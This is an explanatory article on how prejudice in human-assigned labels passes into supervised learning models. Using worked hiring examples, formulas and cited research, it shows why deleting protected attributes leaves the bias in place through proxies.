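# How prejudice in human labels passes into supervised learning models, and why removing protected attributes does not remove it

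## How a supervised model learns from human judgements

Supervised learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program works out a rule from examples that already have answers. For instance, a bank supplies old loan files marked "repaid" or "defaulted", and the resulting model predicts the outcome of new loans. The answers are often human judgements, such as a recruiter's decision, a teacher's mark or a stranger's opinion that a comment is offensive. Training adjusts a model until it agrees with those judgements as closely as it can, and nothing in the procedure checks whether they were fair. If recruiters marked women down for years, a model that does the same will match their decisions better than one that treats women equally, so training will favour the model that marks women down.

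Hiring is a good example, partly because the use of AI in it is now so common. Charlotte Burrows (2026), a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US job discrimination law, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that many workers now apply through AI screeners. In *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst (2015) told the EEOC that data mining could reduce discrimination by formalising decisions and leaving less room for individual bias, but called it "dangerously naïve" to expect this to happen automatically.

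### A model that imitates recruiters

Suppose a firm keeps 10,000 old job applications and a record of whether a recruiter invited each applicant to interview. The inputs are the facts about an applicant that the firm gives the model, such as degree, years of experience, earlier job titles and the words of the CV. Each application also has a label, which is the answer the model learns to predict. Here the label is the recruiter's decision, 1 for an invitation and 0 for a rejection. The model computes a score between 0 and 1 from the inputs.

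Training starts with a more or less arbitrary scoring rule and corrects it. A formula called the loss measures how far each score is from its label, and a common choice is the square of the difference. If a recruiter rejected a strong applicant, her label is 0, so a score of 0.9 gives a loss of (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, while a score of 0.1 gives a loss of only 0.01. Training adjusts the rule to lower the total loss over all the examples, so her rejection pulls down the scores of other people with similar files. This process moves scores toward the best possible ones under the chosen loss. For squared loss, *Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, gives the best possible score for any set of inputs as the share of people with those inputs whose label is 1. If recruiters invited 30 of every 100 applicants with a certain profile, the ideal score for that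 profile is 0.30, even if they should have invited 60.

The model learns which details of an application best separate the applicants who were invited from those who were rejected. Barocas and Selbst give the example of an employer who has consistently turned away graduates of women's colleges or historically black colleges. A model can learn from those decisions that such a degree marks a poor candidate. "The computer necessarily takes its training examples as ground truth," Barocas and Selbst told the commission. The same textbook's *Introduction* contrasts a pattern worth learning, that smoking is associated with cancer, with a stereotype, that girls like pink. The difference rests on social norms and moral judgement, and a learning algorithm has no general way to find it in the data.

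To turn scores into decisions, the firm needs a threshold score above which it invites people to interview. If a wasted interview and a missed candidate are equally bad for the firm, the threshold should be 0.5. If interviews are expensive, it should be higher. A firm with fifty interview slots may just take the fifty highest scores, which is equivalent to setting the threshold at the fiftieth-highest score.

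Before using the model, developers test it by holding back some of the applications, say 2,000, training it on the other 8,000, and comparing its predictions with the labels on the held-out applications. This shows whether the model has merely memorised its examples, but it does little to expose prejudice, because the same recruiters labelled both sets. A model that agrees with the recruiters on 90% of the held-out applications scores 90%, and that score counts every unfair decision they share as correct. In the lecture *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, Barocas (2019) points out that models built on tainted examples look good under standard evaluation.

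### Where the labels come from

Some labels come from annotators, whom a developer asks to label items for a dataset, for example by deciding whether a comment is offensive or what an image contains. They are often paid workers on a crowdsourcing site such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. An annotator may dislike a group, but ignorance about the group is enough to bias the labels. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2022) describes terms that are derogatory when outsiders use them about African Americans but have taken on other meanings within African American English. An annotator who does not know the dialect can, in good faith, mark a harmless message as offensive. Essay marking has a similar weakness, because pupils' choice of words partly reveals their social background. An automated marker that learns to match human graders will also learn however the graders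 responded to those signs of background.

Other labels are past decisions by recruiters, admissions officers, loan officers and managers writing performance reviews. They made these decisions as part of their jobs, and someone later used the records as training data. In *What about fairness, bias and discrimination?*, the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, gives the example of a lender that used to reject women more often than men out of prejudice. A model that learns from those rejections is likely to reproduce the pattern. Here too, the bias need not be intentional. Barocas and Selbst attribute much present-day inequality to unconscious bias, entrenched routine and the lasting economic effects of earlier discrimination. A recruiter who shortlists from a few famous universities may never think about race, yet members of some racial groups graduate from those universities at lower rates,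 and the degree may reveal little about skill at the job. If a manager rates disabled staff below colleagues who perform equally well, the resulting records look like any other performance records.

Institutional records, such as arrests, insurance claims and sales totals, can also carry prejudice, although they look more factual because they log events rather than opinions. An arrest depends on where officers patrol and whom they stop as well as on who breaks the law, so a model that predicts arrests absorbs unequal policing even if every judge in the city is fair. Health spending depends on access to care as well as on illness. *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) treats it as a biased measure of health because structural racism has limited Black patients' access to care in the United States. Sales totals depend partly on which salespeople customers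 like. Some records, such as whether a defendant appeared in court, don't have this problem. Labels can also be distorted without any human judgement. A pulse oximeter, the clip that estimates blood oxygen through the skin, misses low oxygen more often in Black patients, and a model that learns from its readings inherits the error.

### The true outcome and the label that stands in for it

The recruiting firm wants to predict the true outcome, which is how well each applicant would do the job. It has only a stand-in label, a recorded judgement or event that it uses in place of the true outcome. This substitution is hard to avoid because, as Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) observe in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, "success" in a job is ambiguous, and a firm typically sees it only for the people it hired. For everyone else, its records show a rejection but not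 how they would have done the job.

The harm a faulty stand-in label does depends on the pattern of its errors. Suppose a tired recruiter assesses 1,000 suitable men and 1,000 suitable women and overlooks 100 of each at random, which is random labelling error. If she makes no other mistakes, a model that learns her decisions well will score everyone about a tenth too low, but the order of the candidates stays the same and a lower threshold corrects the problem. A prejudiced recruiter overlooks 50 of the men and 250 of the women. His records make the women look less suitable than they are, and collecting ten times as many of his decisions would only measure the same wrong rates more precisely. A systematic difference between label and true outcome that depends on group, as in his records, is called label bias.

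Li and colleagues offer a formula for it. Write Y* for the true outcome, Ỹ for the label in the data and G for the group a person belongs to. The label is biased if, for some group g,

P(Ỹ = Y* | G = g) ≠ P(Ỹ = Y* | G ≠ g),

that is, if the label is correct more often for one group than for the rest. The formula is narrower than the definition they give in words, which is a systematic mismatch whose pattern differs between groups. Suppose a recruiter sees 1,000 men and 1,000 women, wrongly invites 100 unsuitable men, wrongly rejects 100 suitable women, and gets everybody else right. He is correct 90% of the time for both groups, so the formula finds no bias, though he plainly favours men. The direction of the errors has to count as well as their number.

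Under either version of the definition, nobody can establish label bias from the training data alone, because the definition refers to a true outcome that the data do not contain. Whether a label is biased also depends on the purpose of the model. If employers have underpaid women, salaries are a biased label for a model of skill, though they are still a sound label for a model that predicts salaries. Li and colleagues point out that promotions are a flawed label for ability for two reasons. A promotion is a different thing from ability, and managers' opinions decide who gets one.

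Label bias also differs from under-representation, which Barocas and Selbst treat separately. If the records include only a few older workers, a model may fail to learn which qualities make older workers good at the job, even when every label is correct. More examples of older workers can help with this problem, but label bias remains if a prejudiced recruiter labels the added examples.

### Measuring differences between groups

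Researchers use a few standard measures to study these models. The selection gap is the difference between groups in the share of people the model accepts. If it invites 40% of the men and 25% of the women, the gap is 15 percentage points. The true positive rate gap is the same difference among only the truly positive cases, so if the model invites 80% of the suitable men and 60% of the suitable women, the gap is 20 points. AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Researchers also use AUC to report how well a set of inputs predicts someone's sex or race. Calibration means that scores match frequencies, so that 30% of all applicants with a score of 0.3 turn out to be positive. Calibration by group means that this holds within each group.

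All of these except the selection gap need a correct answer to compare the model with, and usually the only one available is the stand-in label. A true positive rate computed from the recruiters' decisions covers the women they invited but leaves out the suitable women they turned away, whom the measure should also count. Mhasawade and colleagues warn that testing against a biased label can hide serious unfairness in this way. Good calibration does not rule out such unfairness, since a model can be well calibrated to a prejudiced record. The selection gap avoids the problem because it uses no label, but for the same reason it cannot show whether the two groups of applicants were equally suitable.

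### Protected attributes and the idea of deleting them

A protected attribute is a characteristic that discrimination law forbids or limits as a basis for decisions. In US employment, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers race, color, religion, sex and national origin, and other statutes add age and disability. American lawyers distinguish disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment is the use of a protected attribute in a decision, and under Title VII the attribute need only be "a motivating factor" among others. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral rule harms one group more than another. Under Title VII, it is unlawful if the employer cannot show that the rule is job-related and consistent with business necessity, or refuses to adopt a suitable alternative.

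The Supreme Court established the doctrine of disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power*. According to FindLaw, Duke Power required a high school diploma or a pass in an intelligence test for jobs at a generating plant, although neither requirement was meant to measure the ability to do a particular job. In June 2026 the US Justice Department issued an opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional. The opinion does not amend Title VII or end private and state-law claims, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026).

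Attribute removal, which the research literature calls fairness through unawareness, means leaving the protected attribute out of the model's inputs. It looks like the obvious cure because it resembles blind marking, where an examiner who does not know whose paper they are marking cannot favour a friend. A Stanford course text, *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, describes the "folk theory" that a model without race among its inputs cannot discriminate on race. Anyone can verify the removal by reading the list of inputs. It also keeps an employer from committing the most explicit kind of disparate treatment. Isley and colleagues left gender out of their admissions models because a university probably could not lawfully use a model that included it.

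Deleting a protected attribute leaves its proxies, which are inputs or combinations of inputs that carry information about it, such as the name of a women's college. The software firm Evolv, which built a tool to predict which employees would quit, found that the distance between home and workplace was one of the best predictors. Because American neighbourhoods are racially segregated, distance could also indicate race, so Evolv dropped it. People at Evolv recognised that one proxy, but an application file may contain thousands of details with a faint connection to sex or race. Together they can supply much of the deleted information, which researchers call redundant encoding. Deleting the attribute also leaves the labels unchanged, so the model still trains on the same recruiters' decisions.

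## Theory: how a systematic error in labels becomes a prediction

How much of a labeller's prejudice enters a model's scores depends on what the scores estimate. Under squared loss and log loss, the two common choices, the best scores match the share of positive labels among cases with the same features, so a systematic labelling error passes into the predictions.

### The expected label

The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) finds the best predictor by minimising the expected loss separately for each set of inputs. This works because the overall expected loss is an average over all possible sets of inputs, and an unrestricted model can give one set any score without affecting the score it gives another.

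Take all the applicants with one particular file, and let q be the share of them with label 1. If the model gives them the score p, their average squared loss is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p².

The slope of this expression in p is 2(p − q), so the loss is lowest at p = q. Log loss is −ln p when the label is 1 and −ln(1 − p) when it is 0. Its average is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), with slope (p − q)/(p(1 − p)), so the minimum is again at p = q. Statisticians call a loss with this property proper, and *Venn-Abers predictors* (2012) applies the term to both losses.

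The quantity q is the expected label given the inputs, written E[Ỹ | X]. *Omnipredictors* (2021) explains that the best prediction under any loss function is a transformation of q, so switching to another loss does not remove the dependence on q. Real models only approximate this best prediction, because they have limited data and often a restricted form, but training pushes them towards it.

Now write the label as the true outcome plus an error, Ỹ = Y* + B. The error B is −1 when a labeller rejects a suitable person, +1 when he accepts an unsuitable one, and 0 when he is right. Taking averages gives

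E[Ỹ | X] = E[Y* | X] + E[B | X].

The model therefore learns the true outcome plus the average labelling error for people with those inputs. Training cannot separate the two terms because only their sum affects the loss.

### Random error and label bias

If labellers' upward and downward errors balance out for every kind of file, E[B | X] is zero and the errors average out with enough data. For example, if an examiner marks essays out of 20 and is randomly a point too generous or too harsh, a model trained on enough of those marks won't learn to mark too high or too low.

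Yes-or-no labels are a little different. In the classical model of random noise, every label flips with the same probability. *Rare-Tail Statistics For Learning Biased Gaussian Halfspaces with Label Noise* (2026) compares this to annotators answering without looking. If a tenth of the labels flip, applicants whose files indicate an 80% chance of being suitable get an expected label of 0.74, and those with a 30% chance get 0.34. The scores move towards 0.5, but the applicants stay in the same order and nobody crosses 0.5. According to the paper, labels from crowdsourcing sites tend to be reliable for clear cases and close to random for borderline ones.

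Label bias does not average out, because the average error itself differs between groups.

### A worked example

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, and half of each group is suitable. The labellers judge everyone correctly except that they reject one in five suitable people from B. They therefore accept 500 people from A and 400 from B, so 50% of A's labels and 40% of B's are positive. This is a case of the labelling-bias model that Blum and Stangl (2019) study in *Recovering from Biased Data*, where each true positive in group B flips to negative with a fixed probability and all other labels stay the same.

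If group is the model's only input, it predicts 0.50 for A and 0.40 for B. The true share in B is 0.50, so the prediction for B is off by the average labelling error, −0.10. The scores still look perfectly calibrated against the labels, since exactly 40% of people scored 0.40 have a positive label. With only 100 people from B, the share labelled positive would typically land within about 5 points of 40%, and a lucky sample could come close to the true 50%. With 10,000 people it would typically land within half a point of 40%, so more data makes the error more certain.

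Once the model has other inputs, the label error affects applicants in B unevenly. Suppose every suitable person in B still has a one in five chance of being wrongly rejected by the labellers. If 90% of applicants with a given file are suitable, the model gives that file a score of 0.72. If 60% are suitable, the score is 0.48 instead of 0.6, so a firm that invites everyone above 0.5 still interviews the stronger applicant but no longer interviews the weaker one. If the labellers reject half of the suitable people in B, even the 90% file scores only 0.45. Blum and Stangl point out that in such a case the classifier that best fits the biased data rejects everyone in B.

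### How a cut-off widens the gap

In the simple example, a cut-off of 0.45 selects everyone in A and no one in B, so a 10-point gap in the labels becomes a 100-point gap in selection. The labellers wrongly rejected 100 of the 500 suitable people in B, and the model rejects all 500. The result depends on the cut-off, since the firm would accept everyone at 0.35 and no one at 0.55. But a firm that ranks the applicants and has 1,000 places would also fill all of them from A.

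*Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity* (Höltgen and Oliver, 2025) gives a general condition for this kind of amplification. If scores are calibrated within each group, the gap between the groups' average scores equals the gap between their average labels. The selection gap depends on the share of each group that scores above the cut-off. Suppose every score is either 0.3 or 0.6, and 70% of group A and 40% of group B get the higher one. The average scores are 0.51 and 0.42, a gap of 9 points, but a cut-off of 0.5 produces a selection gap of 30 points.

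Their proposition covers a cut-off of 0.5. It assumes that the disadvantaged group has at least as large a share of its members as the other group at every score below the cut-off, and that the other group has at least as large a share at every score from the cut-off upwards. The selection gap is then at least as large as the gap in the labels, because moving someone from 0.3 to 0.6 adds only 0.3 to their group's total score but adds one to its number of acceptances. With other score distributions, the cut-off may narrow the gap instead.

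Calibration does not determine who gets accepted, either. Höltgen and Oliver imagine four equally common kinds of applicant, whose chances of a positive outcome are 0.4, 0.4, 0.55 and 0.7. Three calibrated models can accept different shares of these applicants at the same cut-off of 0.5. A model that predicts the exact chance for each kind accepts half of the applicants. One that predicts the overall average, 0.5125, for everyone accepts them all, and one that groups the weakest three kinds together and predicts their average, 0.45, accepts only the remaining quarter.

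Logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no predictions, can make the problem worse. It adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a score with an S-shaped curve. If group is an input, the model shifts the total by the same amount for every member of a group. The curve is steepest at 0.5, so a shift that raises a score from 0.90 to 0.95 would raise one from 0.50 to 0.68. The shift therefore has the largest effect on the scores of borderline applicants, whose outcomes are also the most sensitive to it. Using US census data on income, Höltgen and Oliver found that a logistic model's selection gap between men and women far exceeded the gap in the labels.

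### Majority votes and held-out tests

Developers often ask several annotators about each item and keep the majority answer. This works well if annotators make mistakes independently. If each has a separate 20% chance of rejecting any given suitable person from B, a majority of three rejects that person 10.4% of the time and a majority of five 5.8%. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) proves that, with good enough annotators, the group gap in majority-vote labels converges exponentially to the gap in the true labels. It also finds that majority voting can amplify bias with a small crowd. This can happen, for instance, if annotators independently reject 30% of suitable people in A and 45% in B. Majorities of three then reject about 22% and 43%, so the gap grows from 15 points to 21.

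A shared prejudice breaks the assumption of independence. Suppose every annotator is prejudiced against a particular college, and one in five suitable people from B went there. The annotators all reject the same people, so adding more votes doesn't change the result. Voting can also strengthen a prejudice. If each annotator has a 60% chance of rejecting a graduate of that college, a majority of five rejects her 68% of the time. Li and colleagues note that methods for combining annotators' answers generally assume restricted kinds of noise, such as random noise, which exclude shared societal biases.

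Majority voting tends to discard the labels of annotators who might correct a common mistake. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) found that it was more likely to ignore some annotators' perspectives than others'. More elaborate methods give more weight to annotators they estimate to be reliable. But if reliability is measured by agreement with the other annotators, an unprejudiced annotator in a prejudiced group will be rated unreliable. A review, *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), describes an experiment in which unfair annotators affected majority voting, a method that models each annotator's errors, and a system that learns directly from each annotator's labels.

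A held-out test does not help either if the same people labelled it. In the worked example, a score of 0.40 for everyone in B has an average squared loss of 0.24 against the labels, while the correct score of 0.50 has a loss of 0.25. A model that predicted suitability perfectly would match only 95% of the labels, while one that reproduced the labellers' decisions perfectly would match all of them.

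Li and colleagues got a misleading result from such a test in an experiment on offensive tweets. To simulate a bad case, they gave each tweet the label chosen by whichever of its annotators had the largest gap in accuracy between African American English and other tweets. As they added training data, the model's accuracy gap shrank towards zero when measured against these labels, but grew when measured against a more careful set.

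### Jiang and Nachum's biased agent

The worked example assumes a rate of wrongful rejections. Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, instead derive the errors from a description of the labeller. They suppose that every set of inputs x has a fair probability of a positive label, y_true(x), which nobody observes. An agent, which may be a person or an institutional process, replaces this probability with y_bias(x). The agent tries to be accurate but is biased against some group.

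To make this precise, they measure bias with a constraint function c. If fairness means equal rates of positive labels, the constraint compares the group's rate with the rate for the whole population. Fair labels give a difference of zero, and the agent's labels give some other number ε. Among all the labellings with bias ε, the agent's is the one closest to the fair labels:

y_bias = the ŷ that minimises E[KL(ŷ(x) ‖ y_true(x))], subject to E[⟨ŷ(x), c(x)⟩] = ε.

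KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The angle brackets stand for the average of c over the two possible labels, weighted by their probabilities. The solution is

y_bias(y | x) ∝ y_true(y | x) · exp(−λ c(x, y)),

where the number λ grows with the strength of the bias.

For two groups of equal size, this formula multiplies the odds of a positive label by e^(−λ) in group B and by e^λ in group A. If half of each group is suitable and λ is 0.2, 45% of the labels are positive for B and 55% for A. The gap is 10 points, as in the worked example, but half of it now comes from favouring A. The formula also lowers strong B candidates' chances less than a flat one-in-five rejection rate would. A file in B with a fair probability of 0.90 drops to 0.88, compared with 0.72 under the flat rate. The formula therefore suits an evaluator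 whose slight prejudice tips close calls, but not one who rejects excellent candidates because of their names.

Jiang and Nachum also invert the formula to correct the bias by reweighting the training examples. But they have to assume that the fair labels satisfy the chosen constraint. If the constraint is equal rates, they are assuming that A and B are equally suitable, which can't be verified from the biased labels.

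### What biased labels can and cannot identify

In the worked example, 50% of the labels for group A and 40% of those for group B are positive. These labels fit a prejudiced labeller judging two equally suitable groups just as well as a fair labeller judging groups in which only 40% of B is suitable. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) states the general result that adding any function of the inputs to the true outcome and subtracting the same function from the average error leaves the expected label unchanged. No method can therefore correct an arbitrary label bias using only the biased labels, however many there are.

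Mhasawade and colleagues use causal graphs, in which arrows run from causes to effects, to ask what further knowledge would help. In hiring, an arrow runs from an applicant's suitability, which is the true outcome, to the recruiter's decision, which is the label that stands in for it. They count the label as unbiased if, among people with the same true outcome, it does not depend on group. It is biased if group is connected to the label by a route other than the true outcome, such as the recruiter's prejudice. A stand-in can also precede the true outcome, as when blood pressure stands in for a later stroke. Blood pressure is then unbiased if people with the same reading have the same risk of stroke whatever their group.

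One test of a model is whether a given score corresponds to the same probability of the outcome in each group. Suppose the label is a recruiter's decision, and the recruiter's only error is to reject one in five suitable people from group B. Among applicants with a score of 0.40, 40% of each group have a positive label, so the model passes when tested against the labels. But 40% of those from group A and 50% of those from group B are suitable, so the model fails when tested against actual suitability.

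The causal graph determines what a fairness test against the stand-in label implies about the true outcome. If the true outcome causes the label and the label is unbiased, a model that fails against the label must also fail against the true outcome. A pass is weaker evidence, because a noisy label can hide a difference. If the label is biased, a model that passes against it must fail against the true outcome, unless separate effects happen to cancel. Failing against a biased label does not show that the model is fair. If the stand-in is unbiased and comes before the true outcome, a pass against it implies a pass against the true outcome, but a failure implies a failure only under further assumptions.

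Simulations by Mhasawade and colleagues were consistent with this analysis. They then used synthetic patient records modelled on a US health programme, with medical spending as the biased label and the number of chronic conditions as an unbiased one. They trained a model to predict spending without using race. Among patients with the same predicted spending, White patients had higher actual spending and Black patients had more chronic conditions. Adding race as an input made actual spending roughly equal at the same prediction but widened the gap in chronic conditions, so checking the model only against spending would have missed that it had become less fair.

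Identifying a biased label this way requires enough knowledge of the setting to draw the graph and at least one unbiased label for comparison. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) describes a method for writing assumptions about bias as a probabilistic program. The method has similar requirements, because it sets the size of the bias from expert knowledge or estimates it from a small subset of cases with both biased and unbiased labels. The firm in the worked example could have trustworthy assessors re-examine 200 random applicants from B. If they found about 100 suitable people where the old records showed 80, the difference would give an estimate of the missing term.

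### When the bias is not inherited

A prejudiced decision-maker does not always produce a prejudiced model. Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, study cases where the prejudice decides whose outcomes get into the data but does not distort the outcomes themselves. Imagine applicants with identical files. An interview reveals to the manager, but not to the data, that half have an 80% chance of succeeding in the job and half a 40% chance. He hires everyone from A but only the stronger half from B. The scores that a model learns for this file depend on the label the firm chooses:

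| Label | Training examples | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success in the job | People the manager hired | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| The manager's decision to hire | All applicants | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Success, counting everyone he rejected as a failure | All applicants | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The true average is 0.60 in both groups. A model trained on the success of those hired predicts more success for B, because people from B had to meet a higher standard to be hired. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal and prove that, in their model, more prejudice against a group makes such predictions more favourable to it. Models trained on the other two labels reproduce the prejudice. Rambachan and Roth illustrated these results with New York police records of stops and searches from 2008 to 2013, varying the simulated officers' bias against African Americans. As the bias grew, a model that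 predicted whether a search would find contraband put fewer African Americans in the riskier half, while models trained on the other two kinds of label put more of them there.

Reversal happens only if the outcome is recorded accurately and the decision-maker knows something useful that the data leave out. If prejudiced managers also rate the people they hire, and the firm uses those ratings as its measure of success, the labels are biased again. Reversal also doesn't make the scores accurate, since the model in the table overrates B by 20 points.

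When the labels themselves are biased, a model can still avoid inheriting the difference between groups if its inputs do not reveal who belongs to which. Isley and colleagues prove this for labelling errors that depend only on group. They compare the scores of male and female versions of the same application. Label bias adds an amount to the gap between them equal to

(average error for men − average error for women) × (how much more probably male the altered inputs make the applicant look).

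If the inputs contain no information about gender, the second factor is zero and the model reproduces none of the gap. Removing the gender attribute is meant to make that factor zero. It would succeed in the worked example, where gender is the only input and the model would have to give everyone the same score without it.

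## Theory: why deleting the protected attribute leaves the bias in place

Real application files contain many facts besides the applicant's group, and some are usually more common in one group than in the other. A model that is not given the applicant's group can use these facts to reproduce much of the labellers' bias.

### Deleting group from the worked example

Suppose again that groups A and B have 1,000 applicants each, half of them suitable, and that the labellers reject one in five suitable people from B. The files now record each applicant's district as well as group. In A, 90% live in the west, and in B, 90% live in the east. Half of each group's applicants in each district are suitable, so district is unrelated to suitability.

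When group is among the inputs, district adds no information, so the model predicts 0.50 for everyone in A and 0.40 for everyone in B. Once the firm deletes group, the model can only learn the average label in each district. The west has 900 people from A and 100 from B, so its score is 0.9 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.49. The same calculation for the east gives 0.41.

The average score is now 0.482 in A and 0.418 in B. The gap between the groups was 10 points in the labels and is 6.4 points in the scores, so 64% of the labellers' gap remains. At a cut-off of 0.45, the firm selects everyone in the west, which is 90% of A and 10% of B. The deletion reduces the selection gap from 100 points to 80. The firm also now rejects 50 suitable people from A because they live in the east.

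### How much of the bias survives

The 64% comes from a general rule. Let π(X) be the probability that a person with inputs X belongs to A, and suppose the labelling error averages b_A in group A and b_B in group B whatever a person's inputs are. The model then learns

E[Ỹ | X] = E[Y* | X] + b_B + (b_A − b_B) π(X).

The last term gives each applicant a part of the labelling gap, in proportion to how probably the applicant belongs to A. Members of A have a higher π(X) on average than members of B, and the difference between the two averages is the share of the gap that survives:

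surviving share = Var(π(X)) / Var(G),

where G is 1 for members of A and 0 for members of B. The proof takes two steps. The difference between two groups' averages of any quantity equals its covariance with G divided by the variance of G, and the covariance of π(X) with G is simply the variance of π(X). In the example, π(X) is 0.9 for half the applicants and 0.1 for the other half, which gives a variance of 0.16. The variance of G is 0.25, and 0.16 / 0.25 = 0.64.

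If the remaining inputs identify each applicant's group with certainty, the share is 1 and deleting the attribute has no effect. If they carry no information about group, π(X) is the same for everyone and the share is 0. For instance, if both districts were evenly mixed, every applicant would score 0.45, which is 5 points too low for both groups.

Many weak proxies together can preserve much more of the labelling gap than one does alone. If district is replaced with a hobby that 60% of A and 40% of B share, only 4% of the gap survives. Ten such inputs together preserve 30% of it and fifty preserve 78%, if they are independent of each other within each group. The textbook chapter *Classification* gives the example of browsing history. Visiting Pinterest was only slightly more common among American women than among men, but a long list of visits to such sites can identify a person's gender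 fairly well.

Even a small surviving share of the bias can affect decisions. With a single hobby as the only input, the scores are 0.46 and 0.44, so a cut-off of 0.45 selects 60% of A and 40% of B. The groups' average scores differ by less than half a percentage point, but their selection rates differ by 20 percentage points. Real files contain other information that spreads the scores out, so a small shift would change the result only for people near the cut-off.

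Researchers have known about this problem almost since they began studying algorithmic discrimination. Höltgen and Oliver credit Pedreschi and colleagues (2008) and Calders and Verwer (2010) with showing that other variables can encode group membership. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork and colleagues, 2012) proposed that a model should treat similar people similarly, which requires someone to decide who counts as similar for the task. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) rejected unawareness, the practice of leaving out the protected attribute, because of redundant encodings, other inputs from which the attribute can be predicted. They proposed comparing groups' error rates instead. According to *Classification*, if a model used the attribute and it is then removed from a large set of inputs, training will produce an essentially equivalent model that uses a redundant encoding.

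### What an audit would detect

The surviving share compares people who actually belong to each group, but auditors often compare two versions of the same application. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers identical CVs under names such as Emily and Greg or Lakisha and Jamal, and the CVs with names that suggested a Black applicant received fewer callbacks. When a model is tested this way, the audit gap is the average difference between its scores for the two versions. In the formula of Isley and colleagues, the inherited part of this gap is the labelling gap multiplied by how far the altered inputs change the apparent group. The rest is the audit gap that a model trained on the true outcome would have.

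In the worked example, changing an applicant's district from east to west raises the probability of belonging to A from 0.1 to 0.9. The inherited bias is 0.10 × 0.8 = 0.08, which equals the difference between the two districts' scores. An auditor who changed only the names would find no gap, because names are not an input to this model, but the real groups' average scores would still differ by 6.4 points. Such an audit therefore shows only that the model's scores do not depend on the cues the auditor changed.

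Both the surviving share and Isley and colleagues' proposition assume that the labelling error depends only on group. If labellers react directly to an input, such as district, more of their prejudice can survive. Suppose they reject one in five suitable people from the east, regardless of group. Positive labels then make up 49% of A's and 41% of B's, and a model trained only on district reproduces the whole 8-point gap. If the files still record a person's neighbourhood or college, deleting group does not reduce the effect of prejudice against either.

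The assumption can also fail for inputs that everyone considers relevant. Isley and colleagues use the example of public service, a legitimate criterion, and imagine that women are more likely than men to have done it. Labels biased against women could then lead a model to give public service too little weight, which would penalise qualified women.

### Omitted-variable bias

Deletion can also distort a model whose labels are fair. Suppose that a linear model with group as an input computes its score as α + βX + γG, where β is the weight of some other input X and γ the weight of group. If the firm deletes G and retrains the model, a standard result in regression gives the new weight of X as

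β + γ × Cov(X, G) / Var(X).

The added part is omitted-variable bias, which is large if group had a large weight and X predicts group well. In the worked example, district has no weight of its own (β = 0), group has a weight of 0.10, and the share of A is 0.8 higher in the west than in the east. When the firm deletes group, district therefore acquires a weight of 0.10 × 0.8 = 0.08.

The formula holds whatever the reason for the weight on group. Suppose that the labellers judge everyone correctly, but that 60% of A and 40% of B have taken a training course that the files do not record. Of those who took it, 80% are suitable, compared with 30% of the rest, so 60% of A and 50% of B are suitable. A model given only district scores people in the west 0.59 and people in the east 0.51, although two people with the same training are equally likely to be suitable wherever they live. If the firm added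 the course to the files, the weight on district would fall to zero. Better inputs can therefore remove this kind of bias, but if the labels were prejudiced, adding the course record would leave the labellers' gap in place.

An audit may be unable to distinguish the two causes. Isley and colleagues show that, for a linear model, the audit gap can be calculated by multiplying the change in each input between the original and altered applications by that input's weight, then adding up the results. Any input that both changes with gender and helps predict the label contributes to the gap, even if the labels are fair. They suggest this might explain why a hiring tool at Amazon penalised CVs containing the word "women's". Most accounts blame prejudiced hiring records.

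One remedy is to train the model with the protected attribute and then score everyone as if they had the same value of it. In the worked example, the model would attribute the 10-point difference to group and none of it to district, so giving everyone the average value of group would produce a score of 0.45 for all. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, propose a method for removing proxy effects that preserves more predictive accuracy than banning contentious variables such as zip codes. Prince and Schwarcz (2020) suggest that regulators could require firms to use models that isolate the predictive power of non-suspect variables. Such methods need data on the protected attribute, which unawareness would keep out of the training set.

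### Single and combined proxies

*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes simple proxies, which are single inputs, from complex proxies, which are combinations of inputs. Its example is a hypothetical school that admitted only boys until a certain year. Attendance alone may be a weak predictor of sex, and so is age alone, but anyone who attended and is old enough must be male. An analyst who checks the inputs one at a time would miss this.

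Averages can also hide a simple proxy. Weerts and colleagues examined a dataset of 48,842 people from the 1994 US census, which records each person's relationship to the householder. The mutual information between relationship and sex, which measures how much one reveals about the other, was only 0.271 on a scale where 1 means the two are interchangeable. Yet all but one of the 19,716 people listed as husbands were male. The average was low because other categories, such as "own child", reveal much less about sex.

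Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, therefore looks for the most revealing range of an input's values. Sharma, who works at the lender Upstart, flags the input if members of a group make up at least a share T of the people in that range. A fixed T would treat groups differently. For 95% of the people with some value to belong to a group that makes up half the population, the value must be 19 times as common among members as among non-members. For a group that makes up 3% of the population, it must be about 614 times as common. Sharma instead fixes this ratio, B, and calculates

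T = Bp / (1 − p + Bp),

where p is the group's share of the population. With B at 19, the threshold is 95% for the larger group and 37% for the smaller one.

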